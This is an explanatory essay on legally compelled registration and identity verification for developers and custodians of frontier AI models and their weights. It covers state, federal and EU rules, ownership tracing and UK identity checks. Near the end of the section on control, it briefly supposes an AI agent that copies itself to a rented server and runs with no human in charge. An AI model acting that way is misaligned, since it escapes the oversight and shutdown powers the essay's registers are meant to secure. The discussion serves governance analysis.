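# Compelled identity verification and registration of those who control advanced AI models and their weights

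## Background: models, weights and the reasons to know who holds them

Compelled registration of AI developers is a legal duty on the companies behind the most capable models to enter facts about themselves in an official record and keep them current. Most of these facts are basic, such as the company's name, address and owners. Corporations, securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have long had similar duties, but such duties are new for AI developers. New York opened an online portal in November 2026 through which large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

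The laws concern frontier models, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Capability is hard to measure. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) judged existing tests inadequate for deciding which models to register and proposed stand-ins such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers have mostly used such stand-ins too, and a common threshold is 10^26 operations.

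### How training produces a file

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long series of simple calculations, mostly additions and multiplications, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The calculations use numbers called weights, which set the strength of each connection in the network. To train the network, a developer feeds it text and has it predict what comes next. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the predictions are good enough to be useful. No programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows, and nobody can yet work them out simply by reading the weights.

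This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Some developers own their chips and others rent them, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages, so more than one company can count as a model's maker.

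Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has about 320 billion weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up about 640 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

### Using a model and holding its weights

Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another. The developer or a hosting company runs the model on its servers and sends back the output. Whoever runs the servers can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts, replace the model or switch it off.

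A person who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model with no outside supervision, train it further, or hand it to someone else. Anyone in this position is a custodian, whether or not they trained the model or own it. Custody can come about by agreement, as when a developer places its model with a cloud company, or by theft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gave the risk that someone steals or leaks a model before its release as a reason for supervising development as well as sale.

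The developer may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Smaller companies and researchers benefit greatly from such releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the developer cannot recall the files, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that misuse takes place where nobody is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

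Distillation slightly blurs the distinction between using a model and possessing one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer can get those outputs through an ordinary API, without ever holding the teacher's weights. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The student is a derived model, a term that also covers any model made by altering another's weights.

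### Why a government would want a name

The simplest reason to know who holds a model or its weights is to know where to send an order. A court or agency cannot begin a case against a party it cannot locate. Company law solved this problem long ago. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) explains that a business registering in a US state names an agent and an address for legal papers. She adds that, when she wrote, this was the only registration US law required of AI developers, apart from rules for products such as medical devices that may contain AI. It is enough for a famous company like OpenAI, because anyone who wants to sue it can easily find out where to deliver the papers.

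If a thief has copied a model's weights, or a model is helping someone attack a hospital network, officials need to quickly reach a person who understands the system and has the authority to shut down a server. An address for legal papers is of little use for this, especially at night. McKernon and colleagues want registers to hold contact details for emergencies as well as for routine correspondence. They cite the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which requires each registered organisation to supply the contact details of a responsible party. Any government can reach the head office of a well-known developer, but it may take hours to get from there to the engineer with the right permissions.

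Another reason to know who holds a model is liability for the harm it causes. Hadfield notes that a registered company is liable for its own debts, so a claimant need not track down its shareholders. That is enough when the developer is large and has billions in revenue, but not when the company has no assets and the people who set it up keep their names off its papers. In that case the claimant, or the state, will want to know the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, directly or through other companies.

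One of the main arguments for a registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) is that a government should be able to tell whether the use of a model is likely to violate export controls. To do that, it needs to know who owns the developer, who can access the weights and who the customers are. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report who owned the weights and how they were protected, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The need remains unmet even for the best-known firms, because their public profiles reveal little about who inside them has access.

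The last reason is that a model's developer may be unknown. Hadfield and colleagues complained in 2023 that the public had no way to know who was building more powerful models. On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared anonymously on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two platforms for programmers, according to Kurir's *Misteriozni AI model podigao dosta prašine*, a Serbian news report. It was free, nearly unlimited and good at programming. Developers guessed that it came from Microsoft or one of several Chinese laboratories, partly by studying how it split text into pieces. Z.ai admitted on 26 August that Ox Alpha was a test version of GLM-5.3-Flash. Such anonymous launches were not unusual. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* lists ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba among the companies that launched models in 2026 without at first claiming them.

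Z.ai was an established company running a publicity-friendly trial, and the platforms may well have known who they were dealing with. But for six days a capable model was in wide use, and its users could not have said who was responsible for it. A register alone would not have told them, because a developer that wants to stay hidden can choose not to register. Hadfield and colleagues expect most compliance to come from people who mean no harm. They count this as a benefit, because refusing to register then singles out developers who deserve a closer look. That seems right only if someone has already found the unregistered model. They would therefore make it illegal to use an unregistered model, so that customers ask for proof of registration before they buy.

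One fair objection to collecting names at all comes from *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which argues that registration is costly to run and most clearly worthwhile when a government can link the information to a decision it has to make. The paper also warns that a burdensome form could drive away the academic and open-source researchers who produce much of the public knowledge about these models. By these standards, asking for a current emergency number is easy to defend, but asking for a long list of technical details that no official has time to read is much harder to justify.

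### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Imagine a company called Tidewell, which has 200 employees and is training its first frontier model.

In March an intruder copies some of Tidewell's weights. The law gives the company a few days to tell the authorities what happened. This duty is called notification, and it ends once the company has reported the event. The office that receives the report may have no earlier record of Tidewell. New York will require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

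Under a registration rule, Tidewell must send an office its legal name, its address and the names of its owners in June, before it releases the model. When an investor buys a third of its shares in the autumn, it must send a correction. According to Guha and colleagues, a registrant usually supplies set facts, often with a fee and generally before starting the activity, and updates them at fixed intervals or after important changes. If the form is complete, the office has no say in whether Tidewell releases the model. Failing to register can still be a serious offence. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, a person who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register within ten days, and a wilful violation can lead to five years in prison.

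Suppose instead that Tidewell must submit its safety tests to officials and wait for their approval, which they may refuse. This is licensing, under which an activity is illegal until an authority allows it. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for developing and for releasing frontier models, but thought licensing justified only for the riskiest activities and possibly excessive for the models of 2023. The US federal government has avoided licensing. Its executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and, as a Hoover Institution paper recounts, expressly ruled out being read as authority for mandatory licensing.

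Suppose the person who filled in Tidewell's form invented the owner's name. A notification, a registration or a licence application could each contain the same lie. Identity verification is the separate step of checking the claim against evidence, for instance by matching the owner's passport to the share records. Guha and colleagues point out that a register is only effective if regulators make sure its entries are accurate, and that for AI they may lack both the staff and the legal power to do so. The US pathogen programme has that legal power, and its officials inspect registered laboratories and run background checks on key people.

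Real laws do not always fit these labels. American pesticide makers must "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it agrees, so registration is effectively a licence. The register proposed by Hadfield and colleagues could work in a similar way, although it requires only disclosure and sets no safety standard. If using an unregistered model is illegal, an office that can strike a model off the register can take it off the market, a power Hadfield describes as an off-switch. Tidewell could start without anyone's approval but could continue only while the office kept its model on the register. How much this differs from a licence depends on the grounds the law gives for striking a model off.

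If Tidewell does none of what the law requires, an authority can send it an administrative order, a binding demand that a public body issues under a statute without first going to court. The order might give the company 30 days to name its owners. If Tidewell misses the deadline, the authority can typically impose a fine or ask a court to do so. It can also ask a judge to order compliance, and if Tidewell still refused, it would be defying the court as well as the agency. Tidewell can challenge the administrative order in court by arguing that it exceeds the statute or violates the company's rights. The effect of a fine depends on whether officials enforce it. Guha and colleagues cite a study of registered clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample had broken federal rules on reporting results. Penalties could have reached thousands of dollars, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.

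### Persons, places and files

States first built registers to find people and land. Hadfield traces the practice to taxation. Rulers needed maps that tied each plot to someone who would pay tax on it, and fixed surnames so they could identify the same person from year to year. The Qin state in China imposed surnames from the 4th century BCE. Later registers covered companies, and then products such as cars, which have unique identification numbers. A car can move, but it is only in one place at a time and the seller no longer has it after a sale, so a single register entry can identify who is responsible for it.

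Weights can be copied without removing the original, and each copy works as well as the first. A registry entry can therefore name the developer correctly but omit other custodians, who may be in other countries and unknown to the developer. Hadfield's system of customer checks works where there is a seller to check. She leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to verify anything. She could treat this question as less than urgent because she took such models to be considerably smaller than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and so below the frontier. That assumption is no longer safe, because open-weight models are now only months behind the best.

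NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reported that when Z.ai came forward as the maker of Ox Alpha, it also put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The developer was now known, but anyone who had downloaded the weights was a custodian of the model.

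## Who counts as controlling a model

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash, but everyone who downloaded it now controls a copy. A legal duty on "whoever controls the model" would therefore be ambiguous, and lawmakers have mostly avoided the phrase. Instead, they assign the duty to one role, usually the developer.

### The roles

Suppose an imaginary company, Tidewell, has trained a model. Tidewell is the developer. The legal owner is a second company, set up by Tidewell's investors, which holds the rights to the model and licenses them back to Tidewell. What it owns is uncertain, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by an algorithm, and AI companies rely mainly on trade-secret law and contracts. The beneficial owners are the people at the end of this chain of companies.

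A data-centre business that stores the weights on its machines is a custodian. A reseller that takes customers' requests, runs them through the model and bills them is the operator of the service. A medical software firm that obtains a copy under licence and trains it further on hospital notes is a modifier, and its product is a derived model.

A controller is anyone who can decide whether to run, change, pass on or shut down a copy of the model. Control means practical power over a particular copy, so one model can have many controllers, who may hold different powers. If Tidewell encrypts the stored weights and keeps the key, the data-centre business can still cut the electricity, but it cannot sell the model or run it elsewhere. If none of the legal owner's staff has a password, the owner may be unable to prevent any of these actions, even if it has the right to forbid them.

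Google trains its Gemini models, owns them, stores them in its own data centres and sells access to them. It hardly matters to such a company which of these roles a statute uses to define control, but the choice matters a great deal to Tidewell and its partners.

### How statutes choose among them

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. The definition excludes custodians, resellers and legal owners unless they also did the training. "Initiated" seems to cover a company that pays a contractor to train a model, though the Act doesn't define the word. The Act exempts accredited New York universities that train frontier models for research, even though they are developers in the ordinary sense.

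The heaviest duties, including registration, fall only on a "large frontier developer", a category that also requires meeting a revenue test. California uses the same tests for its own frontier AI law, and its Department of Technology must review them every year, according to National Law Review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July, would add a spending test. The EU's AI Act instead applies to a "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark.

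| Law | Who is covered | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and California | Whoever trained the model or initiated its training | More than 10^26 operations | For "large" developers, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Whoever trained the model or initiated its training | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, counting affiliates. "Large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
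| EU AI Act | Whoever markets the model under its own name, having developed it or had it developed | About 10^23 for a general-purpose model; above 10^25, a presumption of "systemic risk" and extra duties | No test |

A revenue test exempts small firms, but also well-funded ones that sell nothing. In New York, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product is not a large frontier developer, however capable its model. The federal bill also has a spending test, but a company must meet both tests to count as large, so one that spent $5 billion on AI over three years and earned $20 million in revenue would not.

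The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It defined a large developer by its spending on computing. An amendment replaced that definition with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026. The final text has no clause on distillation, so training a student model with only 10^24 operations does not make someone a frontier developer, even if the model matches its teacher.

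The statute is also unclear about sales. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section on filings, requires a developer to renew its statement whenever ownership of the model changes. But the duty to file rests on large frontier developers, so a buyer that has trained no frontier model of its own seems to have no duty to file. The section also mentions "such owner" and a "large frontier model", neither of which the Act defines, so a buyer and the state could each find support in the wording.

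The EU definition handles this case somewhat better because it depends on whose name is on the product. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat everything the original provider does after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the life of one model, so Tidewell could fine-tune its own model for a year and still have the same model. Under the same guidelines, an outsider who fine-tunes the model becomes a provider too if the change is significant enough.

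The indicator it uses is whether the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a modifier would have to use more than 10^25, which only a very well-funded company could afford. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Even a modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

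Stripping the safeguards from a model usually takes a tiny fraction of that computing. Whether doing so makes someone a provider depends on how one reads the guidelines. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the real test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. On that reading, a change that takes little computing but makes a model much more dangerous could be enough. The Commission's own FAQ, however, describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they pass one-third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

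New York counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer toward a model's total computing. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more. The result is a frontier model because the total exceeds 10^26. But the definition of a developer refers to the computing that "the person has used", and this firm has used only 10^22 operations. It is probably not a frontier developer, although National Law Review advises companies that fine-tune models to assess their position closely. The original developer must still report serious incidents involving its model. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes the governor's concession that developers may describe the limits of what they know about versions that others have modified. The duty to report therefore probably falls on a developer that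 lacks the facts, rather than on the firm that has them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these definitions start with a model and work back to a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for starting with the company. They think training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also improve when they have more computing power to use after a user asks a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing power.

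Training compute is also hard to count. Developers use one model to generate training data for another, restart runs that crash, and try techniques that turn out to be useless. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute used for each of these counts toward the total. Two states could pass the same wording and decide differently, so a model could be covered in one but not the other. A developer near the threshold would have a strong incentive to pick the counting method that favors it.

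Some risks, they add, come from the company and not from any one model. A developer might protect a valuable training method poorly, hire a saboteur, or use a strong model that knows little about pathogens alongside a weak one that knows a lot. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. A pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

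Their sample rule would cover anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing general-purpose AI. A covered developer could then have to report periodically on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. Nobody would need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, the question that causes trouble in the EU guidelines.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in labour law and banking, where they can treat companies under common control as one. Because there are so few firms at the frontier, Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect any attempt to be obvious. They are probably right, but the law has to be drafted carefully. New York adds together the revenue of affiliates but doesn't expressly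 add their computing. If one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its sister company adds 4 × 10^25 in post-training, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, yet neither company has used 10^26 itself. New York can probably still reach them, because its definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert. Read literally, the federal bill's definition of an affiliate covers only control through an intermediary, so it omits a parent that owns a subsidiary directly.

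A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. A group that spends $20 million adapting an open-weight model would never come near a billion-dollar threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They can imagine strict rules on possessing powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that such rules would work without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

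This objection is stronger now than when they wrote, because open-weight models are so close to the frontier. Spending is a sensible way to decide which developers should register, but it doesn't help officials identify the other people who hold a copy.

### Control of a bitcoin and control of a file

Commercial law already has a test of control over a digital asset. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on sales, loans and similar dealings that US states adopt with variations. Its Article 12, added in 2022 and now enacted by most states, covers "controllable electronic records" such as bitcoin. A buyer or lender who has control of such a record gets stronger rights against rival claimants.

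Control under Article 12 has three parts. The holder must be able to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record. It must have exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control. It must also be able to identify itself readily as having these powers, for example by a name, account number or cryptographic key.

Bitcoin easily meets the test for control. Thousands of computers store the shared ledger, but only a person with the right secret key can spend a given coin. After the coin moves, the old key can no longer spend it. The holder can also use the key to identify themselves, by signing a message that nobody else could have signed.

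Weights meet only the benefit requirement, because someone with the files and suitable hardware can get nearly all the use of the model. The holder's exclusive power to keep others out lasts only until someone else has a copy. The holder also lacks exclusive power to transfer the weights, because a person who sends the files to a buyer still has them. The seller can promise to delete its copy, but the buyer has no reliable way to check.

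Identification fails for a similar reason. A holder can offer evidence of having the weights by computing their hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint of a file. But every other holder can compute the same hash, so it is not evidence that the person has the only copy.

Article 12 relaxes its exclusivity requirement in two ways, but neither makes the requirement workable for model weights. First, holders may share a power, as when two business partners must both approve a payment. This covers partners who know about each other, but not an unknown thief. Second, the law presumes that a holder's powers are exclusive, since nobody could prove that no one else in the world has the key. That presumption is reasonable for a closely guarded bitcoin key, but much less so for files that a company routinely copies to backups and servers in several countries.

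The test would work better for the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, since one company might be the only one able to unlock that copy and could hand over the key. But the company would be controlling the key rather than the weights, and that control ends in practice as soon as an unencrypted copy leaks. A useful definition of control over weights can't require exclusivity and has to apply to each copy separately.

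### Counting an indirect stake

Finding out who owns a company is easier than finding out who holds a copy of a model's weights, but the answer can still depend on how indirect ownership is calculated. New York requires a privately held developer to list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it. Suppose a holding company, H, owns 7% of a developer called Tidewell, and an investor, A, owns 60% of H. Multiplying the two stakes gives A 4.2% of Tidewell, which is below the threshold, while attributing all of H's stake to A gives 7%, which is above it.

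H must be listed because it holds 7%. Whether A, with 60% of H, must also be listed depends on the method. Multiplying the two stakes gives A 4.2% (0.60 × 0.07), which is below the threshold. The other method attributes H's whole stake to A, because A's majority ownership lets A decide how H votes. A then has 7% and must be listed.

Multiplication is sometimes stricter than attribution. If another investor, B, owned 40% of a holding company that owned 20% of Tidewell, multiplication would give B 8%. Attribution to a majority owner would give B nothing, since B doesn't own a majority of the holding company. A law meant to reveal both financial stakes and control would need to apply both methods.

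New York's statute does not define "beneficially own" or give a formula for indirect stakes. The office that runs the register could set a method by rule. National Law Review's guide of November 2026 relays the department's guidance on registration and deadlines but gives no method for indirect ownership. Federal securities law also uses a 5% threshold to decide which shareholders of listed companies must report their stakes. That law looks at who has power over how shares are voted or sold, so A would count at 7%. This is some reason to expect New York to prefer attribution, but its statute does not refer to the securities rule. Unless the office specifies otherwise, a cautious developer would list A.

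American banks must check ownership and control separately. They must identify each individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, and also one person with significant responsibility for running it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). A would be far below 25% by either method, but the bank would have the name of someone in charge even if no owner reached that threshold. New York's ownership list doesn't require the name of someone in charge, although developers must separately name people to contact.

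### Hard cases

Renting servers from a cloud company does not change who the developer is. If Tidewell trains and runs its model in someone else's data centre, New York's duties still fall on Tidewell. In the EU, offering the model through a cloud service counts as placing it on the market, so Tidewell is also the provider there. The cloud company is a custodian with at least enough control over the copy to switch it off. It is not a developer under these definitions unless it also trains the model or initiates its training. An official can find out who owns Tidewell from the filing, but might do better to call the cloud company if a server needs to be shut down at night.

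A list based on ownership cannot trace control beyond a nonprofit parent, because a nonprofit has no owners. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the directors. A list of shareholders would include the foundation's stake but not its power over the board. New York's threshold for publicly traded companies is 50%, so a foundation with a 26% stake in one would not be listed at all. A trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, although its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

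A proposed rule on foreign-owned farmland offers a way to deal with this. The existing rule counts only equity, for example when one foreign investor has 10% of a landowning company. In June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture proposed to count as a beneficial owner any foreign person who exercises decision-making authority over the land or the company that holds it, according to Mondaq's *USDA Proposes Major Overhaul Of AFIDA Rules*. The authority could come from a contract or even an informal understanding. A similar definition for AI developers would cover the foundation and the trust. It might also cover a lender with a veto over important decisions, since the proposal does not define decision-making authority.

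It is harder to say who controls a model trained by many people over the internet, because there may be no single company that started the training. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, after a training run that outsiders could join with their own hardware. Their machines downloaded the current weights, worked through problems and sent the results back to Prime Intellect, which updated the model. The contributors were therefore custodians of the weights, but Prime Intellect initiated the training.

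Later that year, Pluralis Research instead split a smaller model called Node0 across the participants' computers, so that each machine held only some of the layers. No participant had a usable copy, so none was a custodian alone, though together they held everything needed to run the model.

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was larger. Its organisers let participants join and leave without approval, and a blockchain system recorded and rewarded their work. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12), or about 4.8 × 10^23, operations. That is roughly 1/200 of New York's threshold, but above the 10^23 that the European Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model.

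Freshfields explains that under the EU guidelines, the provider for a consortium is typically its coordinator but may be the consortium itself. This works when there is a coordinator, as there was in all of these projects. A future project might run on software that its developers have abandoned, with hundreds of contributors known only by their cryptocurrency addresses. New York could try to treat them as a group acting in concert, but a court would then have to decide whether strangers who follow the same program are acting together, and officials would still have no identifiable person to contact.

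A former employee who leaves Tidewell with the weights on a drive is a custodian and controls that copy completely. The employee does not own the weights and, because Tidewell trained the model, is not a developer under New York's Act. Tidewell could sue for theft of trade secrets if it knew about the theft. New York's definition counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so Tidewell might have no duty under that part of the Act to report a theft that harmed no one. The federal bill's definition does not require death or injury.

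The last case is a copy that runs with no known human in charge, such as an AI agent that has copied itself to a rented server. New York's list of "persons" covers individuals, companies and groups, but not software, so the agent cannot be a developer or owe any duty. The original developer must report the incident if the model gets out of its control and someone dies or is injured, but it may have no access to the server. If someone started the agent, that person would be the controller, provided they could be found and could still stop it. Otherwise the hosting company may be the only identifiable party able to shut down the copy, and it may not know that its customer is a program.

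## What verifying an identity proves and what it leaves open

Once a law has settled who must register, officials still have to decide whether to believe the registration form. Suppose Ruth Amadi files one for Tidewell, the imaginary AI company, and names an investor, Paul Brandt, as the owner of 60% of its shares. Before relying on the form, an official has to check five things: that Tidewell exists, that Amadi is a real person and filed the form herself, that she may act for Tidewell, that Brandt is the main owner, and that all of this is still true when someone relies on it. Each check uses different evidence, and a company can pass four of them and still fail one.

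### The company and the person filing

To check that Tidewell exists, the official looks it up in a state's company register or asks for its certificate of incorporation. Either is good evidence that somebody filed the right papers and paid a fee, but Tidewell could still have no office, staff or model. Lawyers call a company with no real business of its own a shell company, and in the US it has long been easy to set one up without naming its owner. Congress found that people form more than 2 million corporations and limited liability companies there each year, mostly in states that do not ask who owns them, as Judge Brasher (2025) notes in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. A contract for computing power or a set of audited accounts would be better evidence that Tidewell trains models.

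Checking Amadi's identity is the part governments have worked out most thoroughly. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology written mainly for federal agencies and the businesses that check identities for them, divides the work into three stages. Resolution means collecting enough details to pick out one person, since there may be several Ruth Amadis. Validation means checking that her evidence is genuine and its details correct, for instance by comparing a passport number with official records. Verification, in the standard's narrow sense, means checking that the person presenting the passport is the one to whom the government issued it, for instance by comparing her face with the photograph. A forged passport should fail at validation, but a stolen one is genuine, so it may not be noticed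 until verification.

The standard also defines three levels of assurance, which differ in how much effort an impostor would need.

| Identity assurance level | What the check involves | What it is meant to resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparing the person's details with a credible source and taking some steps to link them to the applicant, online or in person | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
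| 2 | More evidence, and stricter checks that it belongs to the applicant, online or in person | Also basic forgery, stolen documents and attempts to trick the people doing the check |
| 3 | A session with a trained agent at a controlled site, which records a biometric such as a face or fingerprint | Also advanced forgery and trickery, and later denials by the applicant |

The standard also grades documents. "Fair" evidence can come from a bank or a mobile phone company that checked its customer. "Strong" evidence must carry a photograph or other biometric, and its issuer must follow written procedures under regular public oversight. "Superior" evidence also carries a digital signature that a computer can check, and its issuer must have dealt with the person in a supervised session.

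New York could require a demanding check, because a register of a few dozen companies needs only a few dozen people to appear in person. But the standard covers only human beings, and it doesn't address whether the applicant is entitled to what she is asking for. If Amadi gives her fingerprints, the official can be very confident that she is Ruth Amadi, but the fingerprints are no evidence that she works for Tidewell.

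### Authority, ownership and time

Evidence of Amadi's authority might be a resolution of Tidewell's board, a signed power of attorney or her name in a list of directors. But she could have forged the resolution, or the board could have dismissed her since passing it. A sensible precaution is to confirm her authority by calling Tidewell on a number that did not come from the form. This works well for a company with a switchboard and a legal department, but it adds no independent confirmation if Tidewell is a one-person shell company, because Amadi would take the call herself.

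To verify ownership, the official also needs Tidewell's share register, then the register of any company listed in it, and so on up the chain to human beings. Even a complete chain can end at a nominee, someone who holds shares or an office in their own name on another person's behalf. Suppose Brandt has privately agreed to vote as someone else tells him and to give that person the dividends. His passport is genuine and the share register correctly lists him, so he would pass the most demanding identity check in the table. Using a nominee is often lawful, and the only false document may be the form that names Brandt as the beneficial owner.

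Bank records of who paid for the shares, a loan contract, or an email with voting instructions could expose a secret agreement about who controls them. A prosecutor with a subpoena might get these, but a registry clerk usually can't. Finding no secret agreement is rather weak evidence that there isn't one.

Even an accurate form goes out of date when Amadi changes jobs or Brandt sells. Laws therefore require updates, typically within a few weeks of a change. Suppose the limit is 30 days, one detail changes each year, and the company always reports on the last permitted day. The entry is then wrong for 30 days a year, or about 8% of the time, even though the company never breaks the law. That may be tolerable for a list of shareholders, but it is much too high for the phone number officials would call while someone is attacking a hospital.

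### Compulsory checks in the United Kingdom

Companies House, the UK's registrar of companies, has run one of the largest tests of compulsory verification. Since 18 November 2025, new company directors have had to verify their identity before acting as directors. Existing directors and "persons with significant control", roughly the British term for beneficial owners, had a transition year. Companies House estimated that 6 to 7 million people would have to verify (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*).

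A company director can verify their identity for free with a government app, by answering security questions online, or at a Post Office (Companies House, 2025). They can also pay an authorised agent, such as an accountant, who takes full legal responsibility for the check (ACCA, *Companies House identity verification*). A verified person gets a personal code and uses it to link their identity to each role they hold. Someone who wants to list a stranger as a director therefore needs more than the stranger's name and address. Companies House says in its guidance that impersonation is now much more difficult "but not impossible".

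Geary reports that only 55% of directors and 42% of persons with significant control had complied by the end of June 2026. By 11 November, a week before the transition ended, Companies House had counted 12.18 million verified appointments, or 85.55% of those due, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). That leaves about 2.1 million overdue appointments (12.18 million ÷ 0.8555, minus 12.18 million). An appointment is one role in one company, so a person with five directorships counts five times. Among companies, 88.1% had met the requirements tied to their annual confirmation statement, and Companies House was pursuing or preparing to pursue nearly all the rest.

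The main sanction so far is that a company can't file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities, and failing to file is an offence. ABC Money reports 131 convictions for that offence in which an unverified identity was an aggravating factor, with fines totalling £32,745, or about £250 each. Companies House has sent warning letters about financial penalties since July and plans to mark overdue checks on the public register.

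Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* describes the first three convictions under the verification rules themselves, which came on 16 September 2026. Magistrates fined Jill White £166 and Modinat Banjo £80 after both had signed company accounts while unverified. The largest fine, £307, went to White's fellow director, Marc Dillon, who had verified his own identity but had let her continue acting while unverified. Fines this small would be negligible for a company that trains frontier models. According to Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026), failing to verify also doesn't generally make a director's acts invalid. An unverified director can therefore have authority to bind a company.

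It is much harder to measure whether the register has become more accurate. Verification led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, about one for every 160 verified appointments. It also revealed 14,000 wrong addresses for persons with significant control. These figures are a poor estimate of how much of the register is false, because they may include harmless misspellings and come largely from people who were willing to prove who they were. The people with the most to hide are more likely to hold one of the 2.1 million appointments for which verification is overdue. More fundamentally, a nominee who verifies produces no correction, because the nominee's name and date of birth are right. To measure false ownership, researchers would have to sample companies and find their true owners independently, using bank records or court files.

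The British check also does not yet extend through chains of companies. Suppose a holding company controls Tidewell's UK subsidiary. Companies House says identity verification will start later for the officers of such a holding company and for companies that serve as directors. Until then, a person can avoid verification by having a company registered in their place.

Even so, the programme has shown that a government can check millions of people in a year. In the registrar's own survey, 86% of users found the process straightforward. The registrar estimates that a fully verified register would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year in greater transparency, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year*. I trust the count of verified appointments far more than that estimate.

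### The Corporate Transparency Act in the United States

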